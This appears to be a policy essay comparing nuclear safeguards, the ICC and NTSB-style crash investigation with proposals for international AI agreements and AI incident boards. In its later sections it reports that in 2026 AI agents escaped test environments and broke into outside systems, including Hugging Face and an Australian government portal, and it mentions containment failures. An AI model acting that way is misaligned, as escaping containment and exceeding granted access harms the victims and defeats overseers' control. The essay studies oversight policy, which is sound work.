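Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The inspectors measure stocks, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal microscopic particles of uranium. They report to the Director General, who runs the agency's staff and reports to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 governments, votes on whether a country has failed to comply.

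The Board can withdraw technical help or suspend a country's membership rights, but its strongest move is to report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every country to impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes the decision. National officials then freeze accounts and search cargo.

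This chain separates inspectors from judges and judges from enforcers, but not accusers from judges. A few governments draft a resolution that serves as both charge and verdict, then vote on it with the rest of the Board.

The Board can also act without proof that a country is building a bomb. The country's agreement with the agency lets it act if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. This puts the burden of proof on the country, because inspectors cannot prove that nothing is hidden in places they haven't seen. But it also means the Board may condemn a country that has only been uncooperative and has diverted nothing.

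### Iran before the Board

Iran has been through this process twice:

| Date | Who decided | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Board, 22 to 1, 12 abstaining | Inspectors' findings that Iran had concealed enrichment and other nuclear work for years | Finding of non-compliance |
| February 2006 | Board, 27 to 3, 5 abstaining | The same record, and Iran's return to enrichment work | Report to the Security Council |
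| 2006–10 | Security Council | The Director General's reports that Iran had not stopped enriching uranium | Four rounds of sanctions |
| June 2025 | Board, 19 to 3, 11 abstaining | Undeclared nuclear material at three sites | Finding of non-compliance, with the report to the Council postponed |
| August–September 2025 | Britain, France and Germany | Iran's breaches of a 2015 agreement | Return of the UN sanctions |
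| September 2026 | Board, 23 to 3, 8 abstaining | Over a year without access to important sites | Report to the Security Council |

The chain worked as intended between 2006 and 2010 because all five permanent members were willing to act. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned that agreement three years later, and Iran began to exceed the limits.

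The evidence in 2025 was mostly old. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board's June resolution, cites the Director General's conclusion that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Inspectors linked these places to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned some sites before inspectors could examine them and had not credibly explained the man-made uranium particles they found. The Board ruled that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon. It put off deciding when to make any report to the Security Council and expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States.

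Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. In a letter to governments on the Board, relayed in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Iran's foreign minister asked whether the agency was being used to give political cover for attacks. The timing alone does not show that the finding caused the attacks, and UN Geneva's (2025) report of the vote already mentioned an impending Israeli attack. But the Board, which had asked for diplomacy, could not control how other governments used its finding, and two states used force without Security Council authorisation.

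The attacks also damaged the investigation. Iran suspended cooperation and refused to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. When the Board passed another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors need the suspect's permission to enter, so a judgement against the suspect can leave them without the evidence they need for the next one.

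By June 2026 the Board had a different complaint: inspectors had been unable for a year to check uranium that Iran had already declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board again put off the report to the Security Council, but on 9 September it voted to send one, the first in twenty years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

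Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The Board had reason to be sceptical, because Iran had also withheld information about its uranium, and it could have supplied that information without giving inspectors access to the sites. But a finding that inspectors cannot verify something is weaker evidence of guilt when bombing is part of the reason.

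Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any new measure. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Before the first strikes, the agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and inspectors still do not know what has happened to it.

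### Sanctions that returned without a vote for them

The UN sanctions had come back a year before the Board sent its report, through a separate mechanism known as snapback. The Security Council included it when endorsing the 2015 agreement, to prevent Russia or China from protecting Iran with a veto. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the sanctions relief. Since the vote was on continuing the relief, a veto could only help bring the sanctions back.

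Britain, France and Germany gave this notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Snapback removed the veto by giving more power to the accusers. The three European governments decided that Iran's breaches were serious enough to trigger it, and no independent body had to agree. They had a strong factual case, since IAEA reports documented enrichment far above the agreed limit. But Iran could reply that the United States had broken the agreement first, and no neutral judge could decide whether that excused Iran's breaches.

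The mechanism also could not make countries apply the sanctions. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned and argue that the Council's 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee meant to supervise the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts in April 2026, and in September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every country. Governments that agree can enforce them, but Iran can trade with those that don't, and no UN panel is monitoring breaches.

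Automatic penalties have had a similar problem in trade law. Since 1995 the members of the World Trade Organization have adopted rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, objects. The United States could not veto rulings it disliked, but from 2017 it blocked the appointment of appeal judges. By the end of 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing country could then leave a dispute unresolved by appealing, much as American employers can when the workplace safety commission has no quorum.

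### Arrest warrants without police

The ICC, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, separates accusers from judges more clearly than the IAEA does. A single office, headed by an elected prosecutor, investigates and prosecutes. Pre-trial judges decide whether to issue an arrest warrant and whether the evidence justifies a trial. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, bars anyone who took part in a case before trial from judging it at trial. This rule is stricter than the standard the European Court of Human Rights applied in the Danish detention case.

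The ICC has no police, however, so it relies on its member states to make arrests. A government's refusal does more damage here than in a nuclear case, because the court cannot normally try someone who is absent, and so usually cannot reach a verdict without an arrest. In a nuclear case, the Security Council has the Board's finding even if it decides not to act on it.

In March 2023 the ICC's pre-trial judges issued an arrest warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. He visited Mongolia, an ICC member, on 3 September 2024. Three days before he arrived, according to ASIL, Mongolia asked the court for consultations, which the Rome Statute allows when a state has difficulty carrying out a request. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and buys most of its fuel from Russia. It received Putin with ceremony and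 did not arrest him.

Mongolia argued that its request for consultations had met its duty to cooperate, and that Putin had immunity as the head of a state that isn't a member of the court. The same chamber that had issued the warrant unanimously rejected both arguments on 24 October. According to UNN, it ruled that personal immunity is no defence before the ICC, and that member states must arrest anyone the court wants, whatever their office or nationality. Some lawyers dispute this because Russia never agreed to give up its president's immunity.

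JURIST's *ICC finds Mongolia violated Rome Statute by failing to arrest Putin* (2024) reports that the judges referred the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's member governments meet. The Rome Statute specifies no penalty that the Assembly can impose for refusing to make an arrest. South Africa faced no repercussions after letting Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country in 2015, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukraine-Russia*. Some member governments may also expect to host a leader wanted by the court one day, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

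A warrant can still have some effect. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023, and a legal scholar quoted by the International Bar Association thinks the warrant deterred him. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte and flew him to The Hague, although the country had left the court six years earlier. His successor had fallen out with the Duterte family, so politics helped bring about this arrest, just as it had prevented Putin's arrest in Mongolia.

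### Who would switch off the chips?

Proposals for an international AI agreement have borrowed from the nuclear system for several years. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI could kill everyone. Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI capable of destroying humanity.

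The draft bans developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and requires approval for training runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility.

A new Coalition Technical Body would do most of the inspecting, with staff, cameras and power meters in data centres. American and Chinese inspectors would also be on site, and both would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. The technical body could order a developer to pause a run that showed worrying behaviour. A group of chips would have to be powered off if the body could not be confident that they were free of banned work. As in the nuclear system, inspectors would not have to prove a secret purpose, because under the draft, unauthorised work beyond the limits would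 be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence.

The technical body would answer to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions. Each government would penalise researchers under its own jurisdiction. Coalition members would respond to a country that broke the rules with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work. The draft also commits members to a dispute process meant to minimise unnecessary "protective actions".

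If a smaller country built a secret data centre and both powers wanted to stop it, this system could work much as the Security Council did with Iran in 2006. It would work far less well if the suspect were China, the United States or a country that either wanted to protect. The coalition could search a suspected undeclared site only through a challenge inspection, which both council members would have to approve, so China could block an inspection in China. In the nuclear system, Russia can veto a penalty, but the Board can still demand access and condemn a refusal.

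Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop them. Copying that rule would remove the suspect's veto, but inspections still might not happen, since no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China each run its own intelligence effort, with full access to the technical body's information. China could then form its own suspicions about an American data centre without American permission. But the same government would make both the finding and the accusation, and might also retaliate. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as reflecting where power over AI lies, and neither country would likely sign a treaty that let others order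 searches of its military sites.

At declared data centres, requiring two approvals makes the system stricter, because either inspector can stop a training run by refusing to sign. But when both powers must agree to search an undeclared site, the same rule protects a suspect, because either power can block the search.

A government that wants its own company to win may be as reluctant to punish that company's researchers as Mongolia was to arrest Putin. But the draft also has an advantage over the ICC, because inspectors beside the chips can see at once whether someone has ignored an order, and the draft envisages hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The power to disable chips would be closer to enforcement power than anything the ICC has. It would apply only to chips the inspectors knew about, and Scher and colleagues accept that owners could probably bypass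 today's remote monitoring.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes relying on national institutions instead. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would both find violations and order remedies, but governments would have to make companies obey. This may be easier to start, because several countries already have such institutes. But each institute is part of its own government, which can cut its budget or overrule it. Even if the network's other members could also order a pause, the company's own government would still have to enforce it.

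*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. A country that sees a rival racing towards dominance in AI sabotages the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. One government's spies would investigate, its leaders would judge and its forces would act. No third country could veto the decision, but nobody independent would check the evidence. The attacks on Iran suggest that sabotage may also stop inspections and leave it unclear what the target still has. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine how likely such a "Threat of Sabotage" regime is and how agreements might make it more stable.

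### Automatic penalties or a political decision

Supporters of automatic penalties can point to Iran in 2026 and Mongolia in 2024. In both cases the responsible body made a finding, and governments with other interests kept it from having much effect. A country that expects its friends to protect it has less reason to obey. If the penalty follows automatically from the finding, those friends have to change the finding to prevent the penalty, which is harder when inspectors have published their evidence. Speed may matter more for AI than for uranium, because a training run could finish while a council was still debating it.

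The case for discretion is that findings can be wrong or mean less than they seem to. In early 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had not found them, and several Council members wanted to give the inspectors more time. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no stockpiles. A rule that automatically punished Iraq for failing to prove its innocence would have given a mistaken war a legal basis. Inspectors may also hesitate to report an honest doubt if the report automatically triggers sanctions.

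How much discretion to keep should probably depend on whether the measure can be undone. Powering off a data centre for two weeks because its records are inconsistent may cost the owner a lot of money, but an apology and compensation can repair most of that harm, which they cannot do after a bombing. An AI agreement could therefore make a short pause automatic when inspectors lose access, let the owner challenge it within days before people who did not order it, and require a separate political decision for sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues already let the head of the technical body tighten the training limits in an emergency, but the tighter limits lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them.

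The drafters could apply the idea behind snapback to such a pause, so that it continued unless both powers agreed to lift it. A suspected power could not then escape the pause with a veto. But its rival could keep a data centre shut down for no good reason, so the owner would need an independent panel that could end the pause. If a government expelled the inspectors and kept its chips running, the others would still have to decide what they were willing to do.

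## Accident investigators who cannot punish, and proposed AI incident boards

Iran had reason to keep inspectors away from its uranium because their findings could lead to sanctions. Aviation reduces this problem with no-blame investigations, in which investigators look for the causes of a crash to prevent similar accidents and have no power to punish anyone or assign liability. After AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside computer systems in 2026, members of Congress and legal researchers proposed similar investigators for AI.

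### Why crash investigators do not assign blame

Crash investigators around the world follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. According to the annex, an investigation's only objective is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Countries may still prosecute a pilot or let victims sue an airline, but they must keep those proceedings separate from the safety investigation.

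One reason to deny investigators the power to punish is that witnesses may speak more freely. Suppose that a fitter in a metal-stamping factory took the guard off the press because it jammed several times a day, and that his supervisor knew. He will probably say nothing if he expects to be charged, but if he feels safe, he may explain that every shift removes the guard, and the investigator can then recommend one that doesn't jam. A prosecutor could stop once she had shown that the fitter broke the rules by removing the guard.

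The best evidence that people are more open with investigators who cannot punish them comes from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA, the aviation regulator, then invited pilots to report such errors, but many distrusted it because it could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it now receives about 100,000 a year. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. These figures show that people report more when they face less risk, but not that witnesses to a fatal crash tell the truth.

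The other reason to separate investigators from the regulator is that the regulator may have helped cause the accident. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended a safer lock, and vents to stop the cabin floor from collapsing. The regulator, the FAA, let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, modify the doors voluntarily instead of ordering it to. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 outside Paris and killed all 346 people on board. An investigator employed by the FAA would have found it awkward to explain the second crash, because the FAA's own decision was part of the explanation.

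### Moving the board out of the Transportation Department

The NTSB began work in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress separated the board from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It reasoned that the board would have to criticise other agencies, and could do so properly only if it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

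The current *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter of the U.S. Code protects this independence in several ways. The president appoints five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must have relevant technical expertise. The board sends its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time, and no other official may demand to approve it first. The Secretary of Transportation can take part in an aircraft investigation but not in deciding the probable cause.

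The legal independence of the National Transportation Safety Board has the same weakness as that of the workplace safety commission. The statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a member, yet President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. The board also needs three members for a quorum.

The board is also not wholly separate from punishment, because it hears pilots' appeals against the FAA. A pilot who survives a crash may explain his mistake to the board's investigators and later appeal to the same board to save his career.

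### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The board's investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records and test wreckage. They can also issue subpoenas, which order people to testify or hand over evidence. If someone refuses, the board must ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The board also depends on the companies involved, because its few hundred employees cannot know every engine and flight computer. It invites organisations with relevant expertise to join the investigation as parties. After an airliner crash these usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' union, while the FAA has a right to take part. Their specialists work in groups led by a board employee. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages cannot join. The parties help gather facts and can submit their own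 view of the cause, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on it.

A manufacturer's engineer may know why a valve failed, but the manufacturer may lose a lawsuit if the board finds out. RAND researchers, who reviewed the party system for the board in the late 1990s, warned about this conflict of interest. The system's main protection is that the parties want different answers. For example, an airline has a reason to examine the valve if it expects the manufacturer to blame the airline's pilots. The parties resemble the competing advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, with the board as the neutral decision-maker.

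The board can also discipline a party, though its sanctions are mild. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published information that suggested the driver was inattentive. In 2024 it stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing, but let it remain a party, after the company briefed journalists about a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines plane.

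### What a court may see

Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident, but board rules allow the use of investigators' factual reports. A widow who sues a manufacturer can use those factual reports, the flight data and the maintenance records. Her lawyers cannot show the jury the board's conclusion that a faulty valve caused the crash, so they have to prove the cause with their own experts.

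If the board's conclusion could decide a lawsuit, every party would have more reason to fight it, and the board would have to give them something closer to a trial. Barring the conclusion from lawsuits reduces that pressure without protecting the company from liability.

Witnesses get less protection, because the board cannot grant immunity and usually publishes interview transcripts or summaries, and the FAA can pursue its own case against a pilot. The strongest confidentiality rule covers cockpit recordings. The board cannot release the audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. American practice is therefore less forgiving than "no blame" implies, and some witnesses are probably guarded in what they say.

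### Fifty recommendations and two bills

The board can recommend changes to anyone but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must say within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for a refusal. In its annual report to Congress, the board lists recommendations it considers badly handled. Companies do not have to reply. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit automated driving to the conditions they had designed it for. The other five replied, but Tesla had still not formally answered four years later.

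On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board soon found that the regulator, the FAA, already had data showing 15,214 occasions in about three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were within a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart in altitude. In March 2025 the board urgently recommended closing part of a nearby helicopter route when planes were using certain runways, and the Secretary of Transportation agreed the same day.

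Other changes have been harder to obtain. According to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026), the board issued 50 recommendations, including one that would require more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and warns the crew. The board's simulations showed that this equipment could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026. The board had objected that the original House bill left out parts of the board's recommendations. By late July the two chambers had gone into recess without agreeing, and the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called each day of delay an unacceptable risk.

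Letting the board require the equipment would have been quicker. But the board would have had to weigh safety against airlines' costs and military secrecy, and would have faced blame if its rule later contributed to a crash. Lawmakers with a good reason to reject a recommendation would also have had no say.

### When the FBI wants the wreckage

In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island with 230 people aboard. FBI agents suspected a bomb or a missile, took control of the witness interviews and at first kept the board's investigators from holding their own. After sixteen months the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a crime. The board concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank.

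Congress then clarified that the board's investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the FBI takes priority, though the board can continue its own work. Other countries have different rules. After the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000, British investigators complained that the French judicial inquiry had seriously impeded their part in the technical investigation.

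A priority rule determines who examines the wreckage first, but it does little to encourage witnesses to speak candidly, because once criminal investigators appear, a sensible lawyer will tell a witness not to talk to anyone.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy this model for computer security. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board for serious cyberattacks. He modelled it on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in February 2022 as the Cyber Safety Review Board. A DHS official chaired it, and its fifteen part-time members came from government and from companies including Google, Microsoft and Verizon.

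The board could ask for documents and interviews but had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse. It also did not have to investigate any particular kind of incident. Biden had ordered it to begin with the Russian operation that broke into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds, but it reviewed a flaw in the widely used program Log4j instead. A SolarWinds review might have embarrassed both the government and Microsoft, and people from both sat on the board. That does not prove that they avoided the subject, but a board that chooses its own cases and has members with something to lose will be suspected of doing so.

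Its third and last report, published in April 2024, shows that such a board can still be useful. Chinese hackers had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, then admitted privately to the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only the following March, after repeated questions from the board, and might not have done so without an outside investigator.

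Microsoft cooperated in that review. The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, withdrew from it because Google competes with Microsoft. Such withdrawals address conflicts of interest, but they also remove some of the people who know most about the subject.

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law. The president or two-thirds of the members could have ordered a review, so a reluctant secretary could not have prevented one. DHS also asked for limited subpoena power. Congress did not pass the bill, so the board still existed only by executive order when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. DHS promptly dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for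 Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes a letter in which four Democratic senators asked for the board's return.

### Four proposals for AI incidents

Interest in such a board revived after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In September Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that developers currently control the scope, terms and timing of most outside examinations. In November Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the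 part of DHS that helps defend federal networks.

Two other proposals come from outside government. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, outlined a federal investigator in a newspaper article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people in policy work, wrote a framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, the framework is meant for the state's regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI products while exempt from some rules.

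| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | Institute for Law & AI | Aspen framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major incidents, mainly on federal or critical infrastructure systems; also near misses | Majority vote of the board, using published criteria | Clear triggers, with each inquiry limited to the incident | Direct harm from a generative AI system |
| Subpoena | Yes | Not among the announced powers | Yes, for documents and testimony | None announced; developers join the inquiry |
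| Place in government | Independent board | Inside CISA | One federal body with priority over others | Utah's AI policy office |
| Confidentiality | Anonymised near-miss reports; public findings | Rules to protect sensitive material | Protection in law for certain confidential information | Companies pledge to publish findings |
| Findings and liability | Board assigns no fault or liability | Board assigns no civil or criminal liability | No rule announced | Root causes, not enforcement |
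| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not law | Introduced, not law | Published proposal | Published proposal |

Two other bills address some of the same issues. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Secretary of Commerce, with members chosen by the secretary and the heads of other agencies. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 21 July, with no co-sponsors. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

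#### Trigger

The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, so nobody can accuse it of avoiding an embarrassing one. The ROOT CAUSE board would vote on whether to investigate each case, which risks repeating the trouble over SolarWinds, though published criteria would let outsiders question its choices. Markey's bill concentrates on federal systems and critical infrastructure. According to ExecutiveGov, it also covers other systems, but lawyers could still dispute whether a break-in at an AI platform qualifies.

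Investigators also need to hear about incidents. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company informed his government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. Moran's seven-day deadline would have shortened the delay in reporting the breach but not the delay in discovering it, since the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

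#### Place in government and power to demand evidence

Placing the board inside CISA would recreate the arrangement that Congress ended for aviation in 1974. CISA helps protect the federal networks that AI agents may attack, so its own failures could be among the causes of an incident. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that CISA has also lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025 and that the administration wants to cut another 867 positions.

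It would also be awkward to put an incident board inside an agency that tests AI models, because the board could have to investigate its own colleagues. According to LawAI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, was among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures in the summer of 2026.

Markey's design comes closest to the NTSB's. It copies the number of members, their terms and the limit on members from one party. The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and it would have subpoena power, which the Institute for Law & AI also calls for. Arnold and Llerena point out that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Without subpoena power, the ROOT CAUSE board could probably learn a lot from cooperative developers, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did from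 Microsoft, but it could do little about a developer that refused.

#### Confidentiality and use in court

Markey's bill includes a voluntary system of anonymised near-miss reports, much like NASA's, but anonymity would be harder to preserve. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of the model and the test could identify the developer. Those who file reports might need regulators to promise not to penalise them, as the FAA has promised pilots.

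Under both bills, the board would not assign liability, but this is weaker than the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits. A board that assigns no liability can still find that a developer switched off a monitor, and a victim's lawyer would want to show that finding to a jury. US courts generally admit the findings of official investigations in civil cases if they are trustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the conclusions of a Navy report on a plane crash, which the bar on NTSB reports did not cover.

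Descriptions of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the board's reviews would not assign liability, while ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* states that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. The second version would protect developers much more. If Congress wants to follow aviation practice, it should bar the board's conclusions from damages suits and let victims use the underlying logs.

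#### Prospects

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies, while Republicans argued for using existing laws first (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Members of both parties have proposed an investigating board, so it may be easier to agree on than new rules.

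Eric Burlison, a Republican, objected at the hearing that a regulation could take two or three years to develop, and that the technology would look entirely different by then. This objection is weaker against a no-blame board, which can investigate a new kind of failure before anyone has written a rule against it.

### Does the aviation model fit AI?

Regulators require airliners to carry standard recorders that the NTSB can read in its own laboratory. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is logs and model files on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer decides how long to keep the logs, and may change the model before an investigator arrives. Even aircraft manufacturers lose evidence. After the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing could not produce records of who had removed and refitted the panel, and it had recorded over the security footage. A subpoena cannot recover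 evidence that no longer exists, so an AI law would need to require developers to preserve the model, its logs and the test environment as soon as they discover a serious incident.

If developers do preserve these things, AI investigators will have an advantage over crash investigators, who cannot rerun a crash. AI investigators can copy the model, run it hundreds of times in the same environment, and change one instruction or safeguard at a time. But some of the original conditions, such as the responses of outside websites, will have changed, and investigators will need a lot of computing power, perhaps from the developer under investigation.

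Interpreting the evidence is harder. When the NTSB investigated a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, it had to rely on Tesla to convert the car's data into a usable form. An AI board would depend on developers in the same way, for example to explain how a training environment rewarded an agent. The party system could bring in the developer's engineers, but it works best when other parties have the knowledge and the motive to contradict them. In an AI case, these could include the organisation the agents attacked, the cloud provider that hosted the agents, and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But evaluators who need a developer's permission for their ordinary work may hesitate to criticise that developer, so the board would need some technical staff of its own. Congress has authorised $151 million for the NTSB in the 2027 financial year, but an AI board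 could start with a much smaller budget because it would have fewer cases.

The case for withholding blame is also less clear. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, told the House hearing that these incidents trace back to people who designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He wants the law to hold operators responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. A no-blame board is compatible with this as long as a separate body brings the case, as the FAA does against pilots. An engineer who fears dismissal or prosecution may hide the decisions Chilson wants to expose.

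Criminal law could make engineers still more cautious. The main US computer crime statute requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of the reported incidents no human asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the statute to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. If Congress did so, most serious AI incidents could be crimes, and a rule like the NTSB's would have to specify when prosecutors take priority.

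Slow investigations are another problem. The NTSB must explain the delay to Congress if a report takes more than two years, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. An AI board would have to publish facts early and issue urgent recommendations, as the NTSB did in March 2025, even though early findings are more likely to be wrong.

Aviation also has rules for accidents that cross borders. Under Annex 13, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the plane was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. No comparable treaty covers AI, so when Australia's portal was breached, the country had no agreed right to evidence held in the United States.

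The largest difference is that the United States has no regulator for frontier AI models equivalent to the FAA. The NTSB can do without the power to punish partly because the FAA can ground an aircraft, and does so often enough that manufacturers take the NTSB's findings seriously. Congress could at least require developers to answer an AI board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal in public. That would prevent developers from leaving recommendations unanswered, as Tesla did with the NTSB's, but they could still refuse to change anything as long as they gave their reasons.

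## Who investigates, charges, judges and enforces against AI developers

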